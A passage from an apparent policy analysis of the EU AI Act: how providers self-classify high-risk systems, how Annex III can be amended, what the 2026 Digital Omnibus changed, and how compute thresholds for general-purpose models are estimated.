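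The Council narrowed the definition to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Parliament deleted the list of techniques, and the final Act's definition instead depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. These changes addressed much of the complaint, but the original definition was broad because a lender can refuse someone a loan as unfairly with a simple formula as with a neural network. The Finnish credit case, for example, concerned statistical methods.

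Even with a narrower definition, some trivial tasks fall within serious areas. Lawmakers removed a few of them by rewording entries. Under the Commission's text, software that advertised vacancies could be high-risk, but the final text specifies targeted job advertisements. The final text also covers task allocation only when it relies on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, so software that assigns shifts only by availability appears to fall outside it.

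Rewording the list can exclude only the trivial uses that somebody has noticed. To exclude the others, the Council proposed leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and the Parliament wanted listed systems to meet further risk criteria before they counted as high-risk. The final Act includes a filter in Article 6(3), which can exempt a program that only tidies the formatting of CVs.

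## Exemptions and self-classification

To take the CV-formatting program out of the high-risk category, its provider has to conclude that Article 6(3) exempts it, write down the reasons and register the program. Nobody has to approve that conclusion in advance, but national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can check it later.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the fullest account of how providers should do this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. Authorities will probably still start from them, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, warns that providers who depart from them will need to document their reasons. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to the newsletter EU AI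 Regulation Decoded, planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so some details may still change.

### The filter, step by step

A provider first checks whether its system's intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. If it does not, the provider does not have to explain anything under the filter in Article 6(3). The Commission puts software that helps job-seekers tailor their CVs in this group because the candidate, not the employer, controls it. If the purpose does match a listed use, the provider can turn to the filter's four conditions. The filter does not apply to systems that are high-risk through Annex I, the list of product-safety laws.

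| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Offering a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking a teacher's past grades for anomalies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
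| Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the case |

A provider has to meet only one of the four conditions to qualify for the exemption, and does not have to pass a separate test of overall risk. This partly answers Gasiola and colleagues' complaint that the Commission had no specific method for calculating risk, since a provider can compare its software's task with the four conditions instead of estimating a probability of harm. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, since the exemption is meant for systems that do not "materially influence" decisions.

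The conditions also overlap. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can take place during it. The Commission seems to have confused the two in one example, a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database. It calls the task narrow and procedural but cites the clause on preparatory tasks. Either condition would exempt the tool, so the apparent mistake doesn't change the result.

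A system that meets a condition for exemption is still high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule applies even if the people profiled are not those the decision affects. For example, software that checks a company's hiring decisions for inconsistencies could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

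Before putting an exempted system on the market, the provider must write an assessment that describes the system's purpose and explains why it matches Annex III, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. An attempt to remove this registration duty during the latest amendments failed. In return, neither the provider nor the organisations that use the system have to meet the high-risk duties.

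An authority that disagrees with a provider's classification can make the provider meet the high-risk requirements, and can also impose a penalty if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid them. The rules therefore seem to treat an honest mistake more leniently than evasion, and the provider's written assessment may be the best evidence of whether the misclassification was deliberate.

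### One recruitment tool, classified twice

An interview-scheduling program, for example, reads recruiters' calendars, asks candidates when they are free, proposes a time, sends reminders and records requests for a sign language interpreter. The Commission treats interview scheduling as part of recruitment, which is in Annex III, so the program is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption. It qualifies because its task is narrow and procedural. It handles personal data, some of it sensitive, but it doesn't evaluate anybody, so the rule that denies the exemption to profiling systems does not apply. The provider writes its assessment, registers the program and is free of the high-risk duties.

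If the provider then adds a feature that ranks candidates by comparing their CVs with the job description, none of the four conditions applies any more. Ranking is an evaluation, so it is neither a narrow procedural task nor mere preparation, and there is no finished human decision for the program to improve or compare with earlier ones. The bar on profiling would rule out the exemption anyway, because the program uses personal data to predict how well somebody would do the job. The product is now high-risk, even if recruiters can ignore the ranking.

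A much smaller change could have the same effect. If forty candidates compete for twenty interview slots and the program decides who gets one, it is selecting people, whatever the provider calls the feature.

Some of the Commission's distinctions are very fine. A searchable CV database is exempt, but a tool that searches CV databases and job boards using a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist is high-risk. A recruiter could type the same criteria into the exempt database and get much the same names. Software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the required qualifications but high-risk if the software generates them, because it then influences who can get the job.

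### Intended purpose, human reviewers and agents

The provider defines a system's intended purpose, but stating one is not enough. The evidence also includes the instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. In its terms of service, a company might forbid using its ranking tool for hiring, while its website shows a recruiter choosing from a ranked list. The European Commission considers such a ban insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote the forbidden use.

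The Commission goes further with general-purpose products. If a provider presents a system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A chatbot advertised for "any office task" could therefore be high-risk even if its maker never mentioned recruitment. This would narrow the gap that ChatGPT exposed, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. A chatbot company would have a decent argument in court that foreseeing a use is different from intending it.

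Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. The reviewer does not change what the system is for, and human oversight is already required for high-risk systems. A provider can point to the reviewer's role only as evidence that the software's own task is minor. In one of the European Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk, and a caseworker formally reviews the results. In high-volume hiring, however, the employer may exclude the "high risk" applicants before the caseworker opens their files.

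A provider might also try dividing a product into parts that look harmless. One AI agent could extract facts from CVs, a second could compare them with the vacancy, and a third could book the interviews. The first and third might qualify for an exemption on their own. But if the agents' joint output materially influences who gets hired, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. A part can keep its exemption only if it is separable from the rest and does not feed into the hiring decision.

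This answer is sensible when one company sells all the agents, but it is harder to apply when an employer connects agents from three vendors, none of which intended the combination. The employer may then take on the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) concludes that the filter will help only systems "at the margins" and that companies will have much less room for interpretation. The guidelines would thus keep more systems in the high-risk category.

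### The dispute over the filter in 2023

In 2023 negotiators set about merging the Council's exception for "purely accessory" outputs with the Parliament's additional risk criteria.

Campaigners wanted neither and asked for a return to the Commission's 2021 rule. Amnesty International (2023) objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and predicted legal uncertainty and different practices across the EU. A statement with 118 organisations followed on 7 September. Aszódi (2023) introduced it for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, and blamed lobbying by large technology companies and others in the industry.

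On 25 September the presidency of the Council of the European Union described the compromise as a "rule-exception approach". Listed systems would be high-risk by default, and providers would use three criteria to judge whether a system was an exception. They would keep records and register exempted systems, and authorities could make random checks. Although the Parliament had mostly tried to widen the list of uses, the presidency reported that the Parliament wanted looser criteria for exceptions, to give providers more flexibility.

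The presidency also suggested dropping the exemption for small companies' tools for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. It reasoned that the harm to a person's rights does not depend on the company's size.

Talks on 2 and 3 October ended without agreement, according to the Council of the European Union. On 13 October the Parliament's Legal Service wrote a paper on the classification rules. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* called it a legal opinion and reported that the office had criticised the exemptions. However, in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, Schmalenberger (2023) reports learning from a request for the document that it was a "non-paper", meaning an informal text, and that the Legal Service had issued no formal opinion.

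The Parliament's leading members kept the filter but limited it. Their revised text set four conditions, kept profiling systems in the high-risk class and let authorities fine providers for misclassification. It also allowed the Commission to adjust the conditions in some circumstances. Negotiators met again on 24 October and agreed on the wording of Article 6, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

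The filter most likely survived because the Council and the Parliament had each already adopted some version of it. Adding safeguards was easier than returning to the Commission's rule, which would have required both institutions to give up their positions and would have made trivial recruitment software high-risk again.

### Studies of classification in practice

Before the filter was finalized, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tested the draft rules on 106 systems from a public library of AI products, covering ten business functions. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classed 19 as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%) and one as possibly prohibited, but could not place the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had predicted 5% to 15%.

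The results varied by function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. In accounting and finance, the risk class was unclear for seven of the ten systems.

Much of the doubt came from a few phrases. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether a company acts "on behalf of" a public authority when it looks for money laundering because the law requires it to. Under the Commission's 2026 draft, an accounting firm in that position acts on its own behalf, so its software is not high-risk under the law enforcement entry.

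By September 2024, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) held 641 systems, including the original 106. The institute cautions that the 2023 classifications did not account for the filter.

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) found that classification also depends on who does it. Only the computer scientists on the research team recognised some cases as high-risk, and only the legal scholar recognised others. A small provider with engineers but no lawyer could easily misclassify a product in good faith.

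*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, uses a much larger sample of 628 German AI startups. The institute collected 2,451 uses of AI from public descriptions, then had five language models vote on the risk class of each and two human reviewers check the results. It then gave each startup the class of its riskiest use. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk.

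The institute concluded that the high-risk share was well above the Commission's 5% to 15%. The comparison is weak because the Commission estimated a share of AI applications, while the institute counted companies. A startup with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. If each of the 142 startups had only one high-risk use, the share of uses would be about 6%. The real figure is probably higher, but it could still fall within the Commission's range. The institute also left out the Article 6(3) filter, which would have moved some startups into a lower class.

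Its 89.6% accuracy figure for the language models also calls for some caution, because the reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own. Most of the errors they found were among startups the models had labelled high-risk but the reviewers considered low-risk, of which there were 49.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's classification tests, including the filter and the bar on profiling, and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven applied it to a real project while researchers watched. The other 67 used it alone, while the software recorded how long they spent on each question and which help they opened. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions and the scope of the Act, but clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably. Many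 small providers will have less help than these participants, whose questionnaire had been checked by two legal experts.

### Whether providers should judge their own systems

Cost is a strong argument for letting companies classify their own systems. The appliedAI Institute cites a 2021 study for the European Commission, which estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply. The median startup in each of the institute's risk classes had raised less than €2.5 million, so an unnecessary high-risk label could use up about a tenth or more of a typical startup's funding.

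Self-classification is also faster than having an authority approve every exemption, which would leave the interview scheduler waiting in a queue with all the other trivial tools. The provider usually knows the product best, too. The institute could not classify 69 of the 628 startups, partly because public descriptions lacked the necessary technical details. But some of the missing information is about how buyers use the product, which providers may not know either. For example, shift-planning software may be low-risk if it works from expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

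By the same figures, a company could save up to €319,000 in a year by deciding that its tool is merely preparatory. The threat of penalties encourages the opposite choice, and appliedAI expected in 2023 that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. What companies choose will depend largely on how likely they think an inspection is.

Outsiders will find it hard to spot a wrong classification. The provider keeps the written assessment until an authority asks for it, so a rejected job applicant is unlikely to see it. The EU database helps, and the Commission encourages customers to consult it before they buy. But it lists exemptions only from providers who acknowledge that their systems match Annex III. A provider who decides that its tool has nothing to do with recruitment registers nothing, so the database doesn't show the boldest misclassifications. New York City's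 hiring law has a similar weakness because it leaves employers to judge whether it covers their own tools.

Self-classification is still the better choice for systems like the interview scheduler, because advance approval would cost a lot and prevent little harm. For systems closer to the high-risk boundary, self-classification works only as well as the inspections that check it. Authorities can sample exempted systems from the database, but they will have to look elsewhere for unregistered ones. Vendors' sales pages would be a good place to start, since a company selling software to recruiters has to tell them what it does.

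## How the EU list can be amended, and what changed in 2026

Inspectors can correct a provider's reading of Annex III, but they cannot change the list. Adding a missing harmful use or removing a harmless one requires an amendment to the AI Act, and who can make it depends on the kind of change.

### Who can change what

Article 7 lets the European Commission add, modify or delete uses in Annex III by delegated act, a measure that changes parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. A delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power altogether. Under the rules the EU restated in 2026, the Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

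The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains the tests for adding and deleting uses. To add a use, the Commission must show that it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission considers, among other things, how widely people are likely to use the system, what data it processes and how much harm it has done or could do. Public concern or a new technology alone does not justify an addition. To delete a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

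Under the rules as written, deleting a use is harder to justify than adding one. A new use must be at least as risky as those already listed, but it is unclear which of them to compare it with. It would be much easier to match the risk of software that assigns shifts by workers' personal traits than that of a lie detector for asylum seekers. Deleting a use removes duties, so it will usually lower protection unless another law already imposes similar ones. A record of little harm from a listed use is also hard to interpret, because the duties may have prevented the harm.

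The Commission will tend to know least about the uses it might want to add to the list, because makers of unlisted systems generally don't have to report serious incidents. Providers of listed systems must report them once the high-risk duties apply.

Adding a ninth area or a new ban requires ordinary legislation, which the Commission proposes and the Parliament and the Council must both approve. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must review the uses in Annex III and the list of bans every year while it holds the Article 7 power. It must also review the area headings by 2 August 2028 and the whole Act by 2 August 2029, then repeat both reviews every four years. A review doesn't change the Act by itself, but the Commission must propose amendments if it finds them necessary.

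It is unclear whether the Commission can use Article 7 to amend the list before December 2027. It has formally held the power since 2024, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the part of the Act that contains Article 7 until December 2027 for Annex III systems. The Commission seems to think it can act sooner, since it wrote in its report that the list can be revised before the high-risk rules apply.

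### The first yearly review

The Commission issued its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It proposed no change to Annex III, which still listed the uses that legislators adopted in 2024. The Omnibus, two months later, did not change them either.

The European Commission consulted national governments in May and June 2025. Many saw no need for changes, and seven confirmed this in writing. The Commission then held a public consultation, which drew 547 responses. About a fifth of the respondents suggested additions to the list. The Commission treated everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with it, so the remaining four-fifths are weak evidence of support.

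The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database, which collects reports of harm from AI, mainly from the media. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% of the total, and a third of those, roughly 380 incidents, seemed to belong to Annex III's areas. The listed uses probably covered a substantial portion of them, but a "considerable number" were not clearly covered. The Commission gave no exact figure because the database's summaries were often too short to classify an incident reliably.

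This work identified several possible additions, which the Commission chose to monitor. The last column below is a judgment based on the wording of the area headings.

| Use | Commission's reason for waiting | Could the Commission add it without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy and companion chatbots | Medical device law, existing bans and disclosure duties cover some of the risk | Doubtful, because no area clearly fits |
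| Screening tenants; deciding who can get telecoms or utilities | Guidelines may clarify the position; it wants data on actual harm | Probably, as essential private services |
| Car, home and disability insurance | Same as for tenant screening | Probably, alongside life and health insurance |
| Debt collection | It wants to see how widely companies use it and whom it harms | Probably, under essential services or justice |
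| Political disinformation | Disclosure duties and other EU laws cover part of it | Probably, under democratic processes |

The Commission rejected some other suggestions because the risk was too low. For example, it decided that cameras that detect traffic offences did not match the listed police uses, mainly because the offences are usually administrative and the consequences less intrusive.

The Commission's main argument for waiting was that the high-risk duties had not started and its classification guidelines were not ready. That is a good reason not to reword entries that nobody has yet applied, but a weaker one for leaving out tenant screening, since experience with hiring software will be little help in understanding how landlords' software treats tenants. The postponement also leaves less time to gather experience with the current entries, because the Annex III duties now begin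 only eight months before the Commission must report on whether the list needs new areas.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

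The European Commission called its amendments "technical in nature" and did not prepare an impact assessment, saying there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. It also said the proposal would not affect which AI systems the Act regulated. That was largely true of the proposal, but the Parliament and the Council then made changes that did affect which systems were regulated.

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted text, July 2026 | Effect |
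|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Annex III duties (Article 113) | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | Postponing |
| Start of Annex I duties (Article 113) | Twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | Postponing |
| "Safety component" (Articles 3(14) and 6(1a)–(1c)) | No change | Narrower definition and a new exclusion | Narrowing |
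| Machinery (Annex I) | No change | Moved to sectoral rules | Narrowing, until the machinery law gains matching duties |
| Duties that overlap with product laws (Article 2(13)) | No change | Commission to specify which duties can be limited | Narrowing the duties but not the category |
| Registration of exempted systems (Article 49(2)) | Abolished | Kept, with a shorter form | No change in scope |
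| Sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | No ban | Two bans, applying from 2 December 2026 | Widening |
| Machine-readable marking by AI generators already on sale (Article 111(4)) | Six months' grace | Four months' grace, to 2 December 2026 | Postponing |

### Fixed dates and older products

The Commission wanted to be able to start the high-risk duties early. For instance, if it had confirmed in January 2027 that enough standards were ready, the Annex III duties would have begun that July. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Parliament and the Council both worried about companies not knowing when the rules would start. They therefore made the latest possible dates the fixed start dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start.

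The later dates can also permanently exempt some systems. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a CV-ranking program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

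Postponement thus permanently narrows the category in one respect, because it adds sixteen months' worth of Annex III products to those that can stay outside it. The size of the effect depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products constantly, so many products will probably lose the protection within a few years. But the companies now have a reason to describe each update as minor, and they will usually be the first to judge whether it is.

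### Product rules

The narrower definition of "safety component" excludes software that serves only convenience or efficiency. However, Article 6(1b) limits this exclusion considerably by covering systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever their provider intended.

AI inside a regulated product can be high-risk under Annex I only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Some wireless products need one only because they might interfere with other radio signals. Under Article 6(1c), that assessment no longer counts towards making the AI high-risk if the interference poses no danger to health or safety.

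The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, such as aircraft, and the requirements are supposed to come through the product's own law instead. The Parliament had wanted to move every law in Section A, according to AI Law Wiki, a less authoritative source than the official texts. The other eleven entries, including medical devices, stayed in Section A.

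One example is a factory robot whose AI stops its arm when a worker comes too close. Before the Omnibus, its manufacturer would have had to follow both the machinery law and the AI Act's high-risk duties. Now the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that match the AI Act's, including those on quality management and reporting serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer will then have one set of rules and much the same duties, but if the Commission is late, the robot could be high-risk without any of the AI-specific duties that label is meant to bring.

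For products still in Section A, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties overlap with product law enough to be limited. It can limit a duty only if the product law protects people at least as well and overall protection does not fall. For example, a manufacturer of medical software might no longer have to follow two sets of risk-management rules. Hiring and credit software cannot benefit, because it is classed as high-risk under Annex III. Article 7 sets no deadline for adding a missing use to that annex.

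### The registration duty that survived

The European Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they exempt under Article 6(3), because it considered registration disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. Providers would still have written an assessment, but authorities could have requested it only if they already knew about the system. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council reinstated the registration requirement.

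The 2024 text required the registration form to include a short summary of why the provider considered the system exempt and a list of the countries where it was available. The final compromise removed both items. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, such as "narrow procedural task". A journalist or a rejected job applicant can therefore see which exemption a company claimed but not its reasoning, which makes a doubtful claim harder to spot.

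### Why the bans moved quickly

The November proposal contained no new bans. Around the turn of the year, people used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images from ordinary photographs of women and children. France and Spain then pushed to include a ban in the Council's negotiating position. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports that Germany and Slovakia supported them. The Parliament also wanted a ban, and the May deal included one.

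Grok is widely seen as the trigger for the ban, though the law does not name it and refers only to the widespread use of such systems. The timing fits, but the problem was not new. Incidents before June 2025 had included sexual deepfakes of adults and minors, and several respondents raised the issue in that summer's consultation. The Commission thus had evidence of the harm before it made a proposal without a ban, so Grok probably added more political pressure than information.

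The European Commission also concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people did not cover these systems. Those bans concern AI that pushes people into harmful behaviour, but someone can be the victim of a sexual deepfake without having done anything. Negotiators had already agreed to close this gap when the Commission reported it on 20 May.

Legislators wrote the new bans to avoid Annex III's reliance on the provider's intended purpose. The bans cover systems made to produce the prohibited images, such as "nudifier" apps, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and produce such images as a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law even if its terms of service forbid sexual images. Users break it only if they set out to create the material.

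The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, so it leaves out cartoons and images of invented adults. Providers can still develop the technical ability to generate images the ban covers, as long as they do not release a system that breaks it. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

Under the formal rules, the ban should have taken longer than adding tenant screening to Annex III, because a new ban needs the Parliament and the Council to agree on a law, while the addition would need only a delegated act. But the Omnibus was already under negotiation, with an August deadline. The victims were also easy to identify, and few companies would publicly defend the practice. In contrast, a tenant rejected by screening software may never learn that it was used. Even if many did, the Commission would still have to show that the risk matched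 that of the uses already on the list, and landlords and software companies could defend screening as ordinary business.

### Cosmetic change or deregulation

Some critics call the Omnibus cosmetic. The uses in Annex III are unchanged, and so are most of the duties. A company selling recruitment software has more time, but it still has to prepare for nearly everything it would have faced in 2026. The European Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. Based on the compliance costs that the appliedAI Institute cited, that equals the combined first-year spending of about 900 to 2,000 companies, each with 50 employees and one high-risk product. The estimate predates the Parliament's and the Council's changes, including the decision to keep registration.

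Other critics call it deregulation, and they have a good case on timing. Someone rejected by an unfair hiring program in early 2027 will not have the protection the original Act promised by then, and the program may remain outside the high-risk duties for years. Their case is less certain on products. The new exclusion for wireless products does narrow the high-risk category, but the effect of moving machinery and limiting overlapping duties depends on delegated acts the Commission still has to write. If those acts keep the promised level of protection, the main change for manufacturers will be less duplicate paperwork.

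Support in the European Parliament weakened as the text developed. In March, members adopted their negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Cyprus News Agency. In June, they approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Abstentions rose much more than votes against. Some members who disliked the final text may have abstained because rejecting it would have meant losing the new bans and letting the high-risk duties begin in August, before the supporting standards were ready.

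## Compute thresholds and why a fixed number covers more models each year

The AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models is still the 10^25 FLOP that negotiators agreed on in December 2023, and the Digital Omnibus did not change it. Only a handful of models had passed the threshold by then, but dozens have since, because developers keep training larger models.

### Estimating training compute

A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. It learns from text split into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. For every token, the computers perform about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and roughly four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The usual estimate is therefore

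C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

or almost four times the EU threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared this estimate with a more detailed one that allowed for the length of the training texts. The detailed figure was 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

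For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them for each token would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on Llama's data. That is well below the EU threshold, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as Llama.

Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. If a company runs 16,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip averages 40% of its maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, the chips together perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, close to Llama's total. Erben and colleagues mostly prefer this method for regulation because it reveals less about a model's design and a cloud provider could help check it. They also suggest asking companies for both estimates and investigating any model that performs unusually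 well for its declared compute.

The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. This doesn't change the EU classification of a model at 10^26, but a company whose estimates range from 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 could honestly place its model on either side of the threshold.

### Where 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 come from

The lowest of the three numbers is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission considered typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula, such a model would be trained on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B was.

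The consultation draft had used 10^22, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The European Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its smaller reference models were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It also added a condition that the model must be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video.

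Neither test is conclusive. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The number is useful mainly because small developers don't have to define "significant generality" for themselves.

The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose it to capture the most advanced models of the time. That fits the estimates of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, which put the leading models just above the threshold, with GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a figure of four models above the threshold at the end of 2023.

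The United States set a higher threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a smaller size.

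President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model Epoch estimated to exceed 10^26, came out the following month. Its developer, xAI, may still have had to report the training run while the order was in force, because it covered models in development as well as finished ones.

The Biden administration used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have restricted exports of advanced chips and of the parameters of certain "controlled models". In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it. Neither federal threshold therefore lasted long enough to become outdated. California's frontier AI law still uses 10^26 and adds a revenue test for its heaviest duties.

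### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers usually know in advance because training takes a lot of planning, including allocating computing resources beforehand, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing the Act. Erben and colleagues estimated that a developer could be sufficiently certain of passing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. Nobody can test the model at that stage, so the AI Office learns from an early notification that a large model is coming but very little about how dangerous it will be.

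The provider can use its notification to argue that the model does not belong in the upper tier, for instance by showing that it falls well short of the most advanced models despite its training compute. The burden is on the provider, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so an argument that might work at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will be harder to make at 10^27.

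If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that ignores them while waiting risks breaching them. This process is much stricter than the Article 6(3) filter, which providers can apply without waiting for a decision.

The right to contest the presumption also partly offsets the threshold's ageing. The Act defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the legal standard rises as those models improve, even though the compute threshold stays fixed. The provider of a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case today than it would have had in 2023. But the provider has to prepare that case and the AI Office has to review it, and the number of such models keeps growing.

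### How quickly the threshold falls behind

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, the largest training run is 20 times bigger after two years and 91 times bigger after three. The three-year increase is 64 times at the lower rate and 125 times at the higher one, so even at the lower rate the largest runs come to far exceed a fixed threshold.

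Three years have passed since the negotiators' agreement. If training compute had grown by a factor of 4.5 each year from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's level, the largest run would now use around 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 460 times the threshold. This figure is an extrapolation because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

A gap of that size changes what kind of model the category covers. In 2023, a developer had to train one of the world's largest models to reach 10^25. When the largest run uses hundreds of times that much compute, a company can train a cheap everyday model with a hundredth of the largest run's compute and still exceed the threshold. As chips get cheaper, companies far behind the leaders can exceed it too.

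### Forecasts and the count so far

To forecast how many models would pass each threshold, Kumar and Manning first estimated the whole industry's future computing power. They expected the compute available for AI to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users.

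The researchers then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database. Models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the year's largest run had accounted for a fairly steady share of each year's total, about 90%. The researchers ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, including the largest run's share of the total.

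The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
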